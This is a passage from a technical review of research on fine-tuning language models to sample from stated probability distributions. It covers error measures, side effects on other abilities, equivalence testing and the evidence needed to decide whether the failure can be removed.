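The researchers also compared the models' next-token probabilities with the target's, using a measure they call logit KL. After fine-tuning, it fell by roughly a factor of ten, for example from 3.3 to 0.31 in Qwen3-14B on held-out families. To check whether the models had learned to respond only to one template, the researchers reworded 18 of the test prompts by phrasing them as questions, putting the parameters in JSON, or adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather at the start. For all 12 models, the fine-tuned version had a lower logit KL on its worst wording than the original had on its best. Every wording still named a distribution and its parameters, so this test doesn't cover everyday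 requests such as "say heads seven times out of ten".

A general flattening of the probabilities can't explain the gains. Baldelli and colleagues ran the original models at seven temperatures and chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, which no user can do. Even then, the original models had higher error than both trained versions in 10 of the 12 cases. The trained models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before, or better, in nearly every case. Flattening the probabilities everywhere would have made those predictions worse.

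They also ran Zhang and colleagues' recipe on these tests to see whether learning to spread answers evenly would be enough. It reduced Qwen3-14B's logit KL on held-out families from 3.3 to 1.8, using about seven times as many steps as soft-target training, which reached 0.31. Practice with uniform targets therefore helps somewhat, but most of the gain came from practice with distributions of different shapes.

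The reverse comparison, on the older benchmark of names, fruits and dates, was closer. The newer recipe had used only numbers in training, but neither recipe had an overall advantage on tasks that were new to both. The older recipe gave more even answers for Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3 12B, and the newer one did for Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

### How far the trained models are from an ideal sampler

With 1,000 draws, a perfect sampler's error on a Gaussian averages about 0.012. The best trained model scores 0.097 on held-out families, about eight times that error. On new parameters, the best score in the table is GPT-OSS-20B's 0.048, about four times the perfect sampler's error.

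A sampler that added a third of a standard deviation to every correct draw from a Gaussian would have an error of 0.10. The largest gap between its cumulative curve and the correct one would be about 0.13, well above the 0.05 or so that fails a KS test with 1,000 answers. Baldelli and colleagues report no goodness-of-fit tests, but this calculation suggests that their trained models would fail many of them, because 0.10 is their median error across families and half of the families have an error at least that large. On new parameters the models would come closer to passing, since an error of 0.048 corresponds to a gap of about 0.06 if it comes from a simple shift.

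Errors for individual families appear only in charts, but the published averages can be used to roughly compare two groups of held-out families. Six have unfamiliar shapes: the Gaussian and Poisson mixtures, a Zipf distribution and the six-way choice. After soft-target training, Qwen3-14B's logit KL was 0.34 on these and about 0.29 on the other six, so the unfamiliar shapes were only slightly harder. The difference was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B, at 1.09 compared with about 0.52.

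Logit KL makes the trained models look worse than they are, because even a perfect sampler wouldn't score zero. The test target keeps at most 16,384 evenly spaced answers per distribution. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 has about 1.85 million plausible five-decimal values, so the target gives zero probability to all but one in 113 of them. A sampler that correctly used all of them would have a KL divergence of ln 113, or 4.7, for the whole answer, which is roughly 0.6 per token over about eight tokens.

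The same calculation gives an average of about 0.4 for the 24 trained families and just under 0.3 for the held-out ones. After hard-target training, the five largest Qwen3 and Gemma models scored 0.45 to 0.46 on the trained families and 0.31 to 0.39 on the held-out ones, so most of their remaining logit KL probably comes from the test's grid. GPT-OSS and Llama scored higher, at 0.74 to 0.85 on the trained families. This also fits the explanation, because their vocabularies combine up to three digits in one token, which divides the same penalty among fewer tokens.

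Longer training mainly improved accuracy on the families of distributions the models had trained on. The researchers extended soft-target training from 189 to 2,016 steps for four models. On new parameters for the training families, the error fell in all four, for example from 0.149 to 0.070 in Gemma-3 12B. On held-out families, it fell clearly only in GPT-OSS-20B, from 0.149 to 0.099. It hardly changed in Qwen3-1.7B and rose slightly, within the margin of error, in Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3 12B. Training on a wider range of families might reduce the remaining error, but the study didn't vary the number of families.

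The two methods gave statistically indistinguishable errors after similar numbers of training steps. The simpler one is therefore enough, and a developer could add it to existing post-training just by including sampled answers among the examples.

### Effects on other requests

Neither method trained on words, but both made the models' answers to requests such as "Name a random city" more varied. In Qwen3-14B, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability rose from 3.5 to 536 with soft targets and to 194 with hard targets. The share of distinct answers among 100 rose from 11% to 49% with soft targets and to 36% with hard targets. Before fine-tuning, four cities made up 74% of Gemma-3 27B's replies. Their share fell to 15% with soft targets and to 24% with hard targets.

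The added variety was not always large enough, and it did not always improve the answers. Qwen3-14B's most common weekday fell from 80% of its answers to about 40%, but an even choice would give each day 14%. The share of distinct answers fell in both Llama models and in Qwen3-0.6B. On NoveltyBench, which scores quality as well as variety, average utility rose for eight of the 12 models but fell sharply for GPT-OSS-20B, from 3.8 to 2.2 with soft targets. When asked for the best car of 2023, the version trained with hard targets once suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which doesn't exist.

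Fine-tuning had mixed results on the exam-question task. The total variation distance from an even spread of correct answers fell from 0.28 to about 0.19 in Qwen3-14B with either method, but rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in Llama 3.2 3B. In GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with soft targets, but the share of replies that were usable questions fell from 100% to 21%. When Baldelli and colleagues counted unusable replies as an extra outcome with a target of zero, fine-tuning raised this model's distance to 0.79.

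### What the training cost

The clearest loss was in arithmetic. The researchers tested the models on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These are the percentages of correct answers for the four models that also had the longer soft-target run:

| Model | Original | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Hard, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69 | 48 | 69 | 68 |
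| Qwen3-14B | 86 | 90 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The test used 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance. GPT-OSS-20B lost nearly all of its ability on this test, while Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3 12B lost little or none. Qwen3-1.7B got worse after the short run but not after the long one, so more training doesn't always do more damage.

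A broader set of tests gave similar results. Most models, especially the smaller ones, scored best overall before fine-tuning, but scores on general knowledge and common sense rose slightly on average afterward.

Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the training taught models to give short answers without working. Every training example was a bare number, and they had turned reasoning off. This is plausible for GPT-OSS-20B, which was built to reason before answering, and a model that skips the working will get many word problems wrong. If so, the loss comes from the form of the examples rather than from learning to sample. Mixing in ordinary problems with worked solutions would test this, but they didn't try it.

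### What so small an intervention implies

The errors that disappeared can't have been due to limits of the models' architecture, size or pretraining, because fine-tuning left all three unchanged and the adapters changed only a small part of each network. Training also improved sampling from families of distributions that it never covered, and memorised answers can't explain that improvement. These results strongly support the mildest meaning of "fundamental limit", which is that ordinary training doesn't reward models for following a stated distribution.

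Soft-target training used only about 6,000 examples, none of which mentioned a Weibull or Poisson distribution, so the models must have learned what these distributions look like during pretraining. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added the ability to turn this knowledge into samples. This agrees with the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 70B was much better at recognising correct coin flips than at producing them.

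In the larger Qwen3 and Gemma models, logit KL on the group of families that includes the mixtures ended up not far above a perfect sampler's score. This suggests that these models learned more than to scatter numbers around the parameters in the prompt. Scattering would reduce W₁ without reproducing a distribution's shape, but it would also put much of the probability between the peaks of a four-part mixture, which would keep logit KL high.

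The results are weaker evidence about the strongest current models, because the largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters and no one has published the same experiment on a frontier model. Larger models did better after training, so there is no sign that the method stops working as models get larger. But frontier models have also had far more post-training, which could make the bias harder to remove or bring it back later. The study trained models only to answer directly, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow the stated distribution when it reasons first. The researchers trained each model only once per setting, so their margins of error don't include differences between training runs.

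The published averages can't separate two possible causes of the remaining error. A model may sample badly, or it may sample well from a slightly wrong version of a Weibull distribution. Listing every probability in the prompt can reduce only the second kind of error. The six-way choice and the biased coin require no outside knowledge, so separate figures for them could distinguish the two causes and would be more informative than the overall median.

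### Training for the proportions of people

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) trained models to match target proportions of gender, race and sentiment in replies describing people across 39 occupations. The target for gender was either an even split or the real shares in British and American employment statistics, while the target for race and sentiment was always an even split.

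One fine-tuning method separates the random choice from the writing. The model first produces a steering token, such as "0" for male or "1" for female, and then writes the rest of the reply. One loss uses KL divergence to move the steering tokens' probabilities toward their targets. A second loss, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses whole replies labeled desirable or undesirable and is meant to keep the text consistent with the token.

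The researchers measured the average absolute error in each group's share over 100 replies. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over all six targets was:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.267 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.311 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correctly proportioned replies | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.333 |
| Steering tokens | 0.085 |

Stating the target in the prompt raised the average error. For an even split of three sentiments, the error was 0.444, exactly that of a model that always expresses the same sentiment. After DPO, all four models tested had an error of 0.500 on even gender splits, which means each model gave every person the same gender. This fits the earlier explanation that training on preferences favours a single answer, even when the preferred replies have the right proportions overall.

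With steering tokens, the error on even gender splits was 0.046 for British occupations and 0.061 for American ones. Even a perfect sampler would have an average error of 0.04 over 100 replies, so little of the measured error is bias. Plain supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well on these two targets, with errors of 0.080 and 0.051. The steering-token method did not clearly reduce arithmetic ability, as Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.4% on GSM8K before training and 81.1% after.

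However, this training stores a target in the weights instead of teaching the model to read one from the prompt, so a developer who wanted a 60/40 split would have to train again. Still, models trained to match either an even split or the real shares for British occupations also came close to that target for American occupations, most of which were new to them.

The method also largely failed when gender was only implicit. In stories about a day in a worker's life, Qwen2.5-7B's error on an even gender split for British occupations was 0.34 both before and after training. The steering token evidently had little influence on who the story was about, and a correct probability on one early token is not enough if the later text doesn't depend on it. Control of sentiment did improve in all four models, most clearly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the error fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

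In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Mistral 7B on several plausible next words for each passage, with targets taken from people's behaviour. The models' predictions moved closer to the range of words that people choose. As with hard targets, examples showing more than one acceptable answer were enough to improve the predictions.

Training can also teach a network to use external randomness, as von Oswald and colleagues explore in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024). A network with random inputs can make a different choice each time even if its inputs fully determine its output. This is a trained form of seeded sampling rather than direct sampling.

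## What evidence would show that the failure is removable

Fine-tuning cut Qwen3-14B's error on new families of distributions from 0.25 to about 0.10. Whether that removes the failure depends on how small the error has to be. No finite number of calls can show that a model's simulated coin is exactly fair, because a coin that lands heads 50.001% of the time would give almost the same results. Anyone who claims the failure is removable therefore has to set a tolerance, the largest error that counts as success, before seeing the data.

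### Choosing the tolerance

The intended use is the best guide to how closely a model must match the prescribed distribution. In the server-guarding game, if the guard inspects each server in 24% to 26% of rounds, the attacker succeeds at most 76% of the time, compared with 75% if the guard inspects each server in exactly 25% of rounds.

For rare outcomes, the tolerance should be relative to the target probability. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. It gave heads a probability of 67.8% before they trained it and 4.1% afterwards. The trained model is within 4 percentage points of the target, but it produces heads about eight times as often as it should, which would ruin a simulation of rare accidents.

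### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test is easier for a model to pass when the sample is small. An equivalence test instead assumes that the bias is at least as large as the tolerance, and the model passes only if the data rule that out.

For a fair coin and a tolerance of 1 point, the standard method uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One has to reject a true share of heads of 49% or less, and the other a share of 51% or more. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 49% and 51%. The number of calls needed is roughly

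n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × p(1 − p)/δ²

where δ is the tolerance. The first 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The second comes from the required power of 90%, because a truly fair coin can fail by landing too high or too low, and each may happen in only 5% of experiments. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, n is about 27,000.

With that many calls, the coin passes if between 49.5% and 50.5% of the answers are heads. A fair coin passes in 90% of experiments, and a coin biased by exactly 1 point passes in 5%. A coin biased by half a point is within the tolerance but passes only half the time. It would need about 86,000 calls to pass 90% of the time.

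Smaller experiments can support only weaker claims. The smallest tolerance that a fair coin can meet with 90% power is about 5 percentage points with 1,000 calls and about 12 with 200 calls.

For a target with m possible outcomes, counting invalid replies as one of them, the following holds with at least 95% confidence:

true TV ≤ measured TV + ½√((m − 1)/n) + √(ln 20/(2n))

The first correction covers the average sampling error. The second covers the chance that a particular sample has a larger error than average, and it is small because changing one of the n answers moves the measured distance by at most 1/n. By this rule, about 10,000 calls are enough to show that a perfect sampler of ten digits is within 0.05 of its target.

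A model that must pass a test on every prompt can fail by chance. With 36 prompts and 90% power per test, even a perfect sampler passes all of them only about 2% of the time. To reduce this risk, the experimenter can make more calls, about 53,000 per prompt for fair coins with a 1-point tolerance, or decide in advance what share of the prompts the model must pass. For direct answers from an open model, the experimenter can read the probabilities from the logits instead of sampling.

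### Conditions for a claim about fine-tuning

Many of the examples here come from a training experiment by Arabi and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes 64 answers, and an answer x earns the reward

2 × (q(x) − share of the other 63 answers that equal x)

where q(x) is the target probability of x. Suppose the target is 70% heads and the model writes 60 heads and 4 tails. Each heads then earns −0.47 and each tails +0.50, so training makes tails more likely. On average, these rewards push down the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. The researchers trained the same small Qwen model on 80 targets from five families, which took about one GPU-hour.

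Testing on held-out families of distributions rules out memorisation, but the result for each family matters as well as the average. When the researchers trained a model on a single geometric distribution, its median excess TV on five new families fell by 33%, the same as after training on 15 families. Most of this gain came from the logarithmic series, whose values also start at 1 and become steadily less likely. The model got worse on two other families. It also hadn't learned to use the parameter in the prompt, since it was accurate on other geometric distributions only when their parameter was close to the one in training.

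Rewording the prompts, reordering the options and swapping the probabilities helps test whether a model responds to the meaning of the request or only to a familiar template. In the main experiment, the prompts for new families listed the valid outcomes, so the model could have improved by copying from the list. When the researchers removed the list, 77% of the median improvement remained.

**Implied targets.** A model may learn to turn stated probabilities into answers without being able to use a distribution it has to infer. The researchers trained a version of the model on urn draws and on survey questions from different countries, with the probabilities stated. They then removed the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or its knowledge of the country. Training still reduced excess TV on these prompts from 0.31 to 0.11.

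Both the untrained and the trained model should be tested at several temperatures. Running the untrained model at its best temperature shows whether training did more than flatten the probabilities. Even with the best temperature for each target, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, the excess TV on new families fell by only 19%, compared with 36% after training. Testing the trained model at other temperatures shows whether a good result at 1 will hold in a service that uses 0.6. At 0.6, the experimenter should compare the answers with the sharpened target, which is 80% heads for a 70/30 coin.

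The model should be tested without tools or supplied seeds, because otherwise the experimenter may credit the network with a random choice that outside software made. A prompt that contains a random string also needs a control. Putting a random string before the prompt lowered the untrained model's excess TV from 0.589 to 0.546, but a fixed string lowered it to 0.542, so changing the prompt helped and the randomness added nothing.

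The evidence would have to count invalid answers, because otherwise a model can seem to sample better by giving fewer valid answers. When they are counted, the total variation (TV) distance can't be smaller than the share of invalid answers, so a model with 6% invalid answers can't meet a tolerance of 0.05. On one new family, with prompts that didn't list the outcomes, training lowered the excess TV among valid answers from 0.625 to 0.614, but the share of valid answers fell from 64% to 40%.

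The model should also keep its other abilities. If it loses them, the experiment hasn't shown that developers can fix sampling in a model people would still want to use. Supervised training on the full target distributions matched the training targets more closely than training with rewards did, with a median excess TV of 0.053 compared with 0.101. But the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 48%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 51% to 28%. With rewards, both scores changed by less than 2 points. The supervised run had a higher learning rate and no penalty for moving away from the original model, and these settings may have caused some of the damage.

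A study should also state how much loss of the model's other abilities it would accept. On a test with 100 problems, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so finding no significant loss is weak evidence that the model kept its ability. The MMLU test had 14,042 questions and a margin of 0.8 points.

### Conditions for a claim about scaling

A claim that larger models will solve the problem needs models from one series, with the same kind of training text and the same post-training. Otherwise a difference between developers or recipes could pass for an effect of size. The experimenter then plots the error against the number of parameters, N, and fits a curve such as

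error = floor + a × N^(−b)

Evidence that the failure is removable must show that the error's floor is below the tolerance. A falling error curve isn't enough, because it may level off above the tolerance.

Results from the five Qwen3 models that Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned show how hard it is to establish that the failure is removable. After hard-target training, the models' errors on held-out families were 0.21, 0.17, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.12, from smallest model to largest. If the error is assumed to fall toward zero with scale, the best fit has an exponent of b = 0.19, and the error would reach 0.02 only at about 140 trillion model parameters. A curve that levels off at 0.10 also fits within the published margins of error. When the training families are tested with new parameter values, the fit with a floor of zero has b = 0.37 and reaches 0.02 at about 190 billion model parameters.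 These extrapolations are rough, but they show that scaling could be a practical way to remove the error on familiar distributions without being practical for new ones.

Holding post-training fixed is difficult with released models. A method used by Jang and colleagues could help. They took the change post-training made to a model's weights and added a chosen fraction of it to the base model. For the supervised stage of OLMo-2, the average total variation distance from the targets rose from 0.24 with none of the change to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125%. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.20 to 0.46 and 0.52 at the same three settings. A scaling study could plot a separate curve for each fraction. Applying one open recipe to base models of every size would be cleaner, because the same fraction of two different recipes still isn't the same post-training.

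### What would support a real limit

The strongest evidence that the failure can't be removed would be a theorem that applied to small cases such as coins and digits. The known lower bounds don't apply to these cases. A fair coin needs an embedding of only four numbers under the 2k rule of Zucchet and colleagues, and *Lost in Backpropagation* cites a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that short embeddings can also represent more complex truncated distributions. Such a theorem would more likely concern training. It might show, for example, that a model needs an impractical number of examples to learn the rule that turns stated probabilities into logits. Zucchet and colleagues expect fine-tuning to remain especially difficult when its target distributions differ greatly from those in pretraining. An experimenter could check this by measuring how many examples a model needs as the number of equally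 likely answers rises from 2 to 1,000.

An error that stops falling despite direct training would also be evidence of a limit of the model, but only if other training methods didn't reduce it either. Arabi and colleagues tried giving all 64 answers in a group the same score, based on how well the group matched the target. After 600 steps, the median total variation distance on the training targets, excluding the Zipf family, was still 0.55. When they rewarded each answer separately, using the same data, it fell to 0.13. Someone who had tried only the shared score could have mistaken a poor training signal for a limit of the model.

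A third version based the reward only on whether each answer was too rare or too common, not on the size of the gap. It worked about as well as the full reward on most families, but failed on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. There the median distance ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 usually doesn't appear among the other 63 answers, so it looks too rare whenever it comes up. Its average reward stays positive until its probability reaches about 0.011, eleven times the target.

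The third kind of evidence would be gains that stay confined to the trained families, however many the training covers. In the main run, error fell on four of the five new families but rose from 0.615 to 0.623 on the fifth, which counts empty boxes after a random allocation of balls. Widening the training from five families to 15 lowered the excess TV on a typical new target by about 0.04. That gain is small, but the number of steps stayed fixed, so the model trained much less on each target.

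### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | The architecture is the cause | The training objective is the cause | Lack of scale is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a base model with its post-trained version | Both fail about equally | The error depends on the kind of training | Both fail about equally |
| Fine-tune a small model on stated distributions | The error levels off above the tolerance, even on the training targets | The error falls quickly, including on new families | The error falls on the training targets but hardly at all on new families |
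| Enlarge the model without changing its training | The error levels off above the tolerance | The error changes little, or the model copies human habits more closely | The error falls below the tolerance |
| Fine-tune several sizes in the same way | Every size levels off above the tolerance | Every size improves greatly | Only the larger models get below the tolerance |
| Increase the number of equally likely answers | Failure starts at a number set by the embedding's length | There is no sharp threshold | Failure starts at a number that rises with model size |
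| Supply a random number | The model succeeds if it can do the arithmetic | The model succeeds if it can do the arithmetic | Only larger models succeed |

Supplying a random number can't distinguish between the first two explanations, and more than one cause can operate at once. When Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned models, nearly every size of model improved and the larger ones improved more, which suggests that the training objective plays the main role and scale a smaller one.

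Jang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of different kinds of training. OLMo-2's average total variation distance from five target distributions was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training alone doesn't explain the increase, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining on code scored 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base version and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. But the base models of Llama, Mistral and Qwen each had a distance above 0.20 on two of the five targets, so leaving out post-training wouldn't remove the failure.

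### How existing studies score

The two broadest fine-tuning studies meet many of the conditions:

| Condition | Baldelli and colleagues | Arabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance and equivalence test | No | No |
| Held-out families | Yes, 12 | Yes, five |
| Reworded prompts | Yes | Partly, with a second template and the list of outcomes removed |
| Implied targets | Partly, since the open-ended requests have no exact target | Yes |
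| Several temperatures | For the original models | For the untrained model |
| No tools or supplied seeds | Yes | Yes |
| Invalid answers counted | Reported separately | Counted in training, reported separately in the results |
| Other abilities retained | In some models | Mostly, with a 2-point loss on MMLU after training on urns and surveys |

The missing tolerance matters most. The small model that Arabi and colleagues trained still had a median excess TV of 0.38 on the five new families, which would fail any reasonable tolerance. On new urns and survey questions of the kinds it had trained on, its excess TV was 0.04 and 0.03. Those prompts state probabilities for at most six options, so the task is close to the simple coin. However, the researchers drew only 250 answers per prompt, enough to establish a tolerance of about 10 percentage points for a two-way choice.

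Other fine-tuning studies meet fewer conditions, since Zhang and colleagues used only uniform targets and Jiang and colleagues stored the target in the weights.

Neither Gu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues trained any models to sample, so their results can't show that training would fail. Zhao and colleagues call the constant part of the error "irreducible", but in their formula this means only that more calls to the same model won't reduce it.

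No study meets all the conditions for claiming that scaling does or doesn't help. Gu et al. and Baldelli et al. compared models of different sizes, but developers had already post-trained those models. Zucchet et al. avoided that problem by training from scratch, but they didn't test distributions stated in a prompt.
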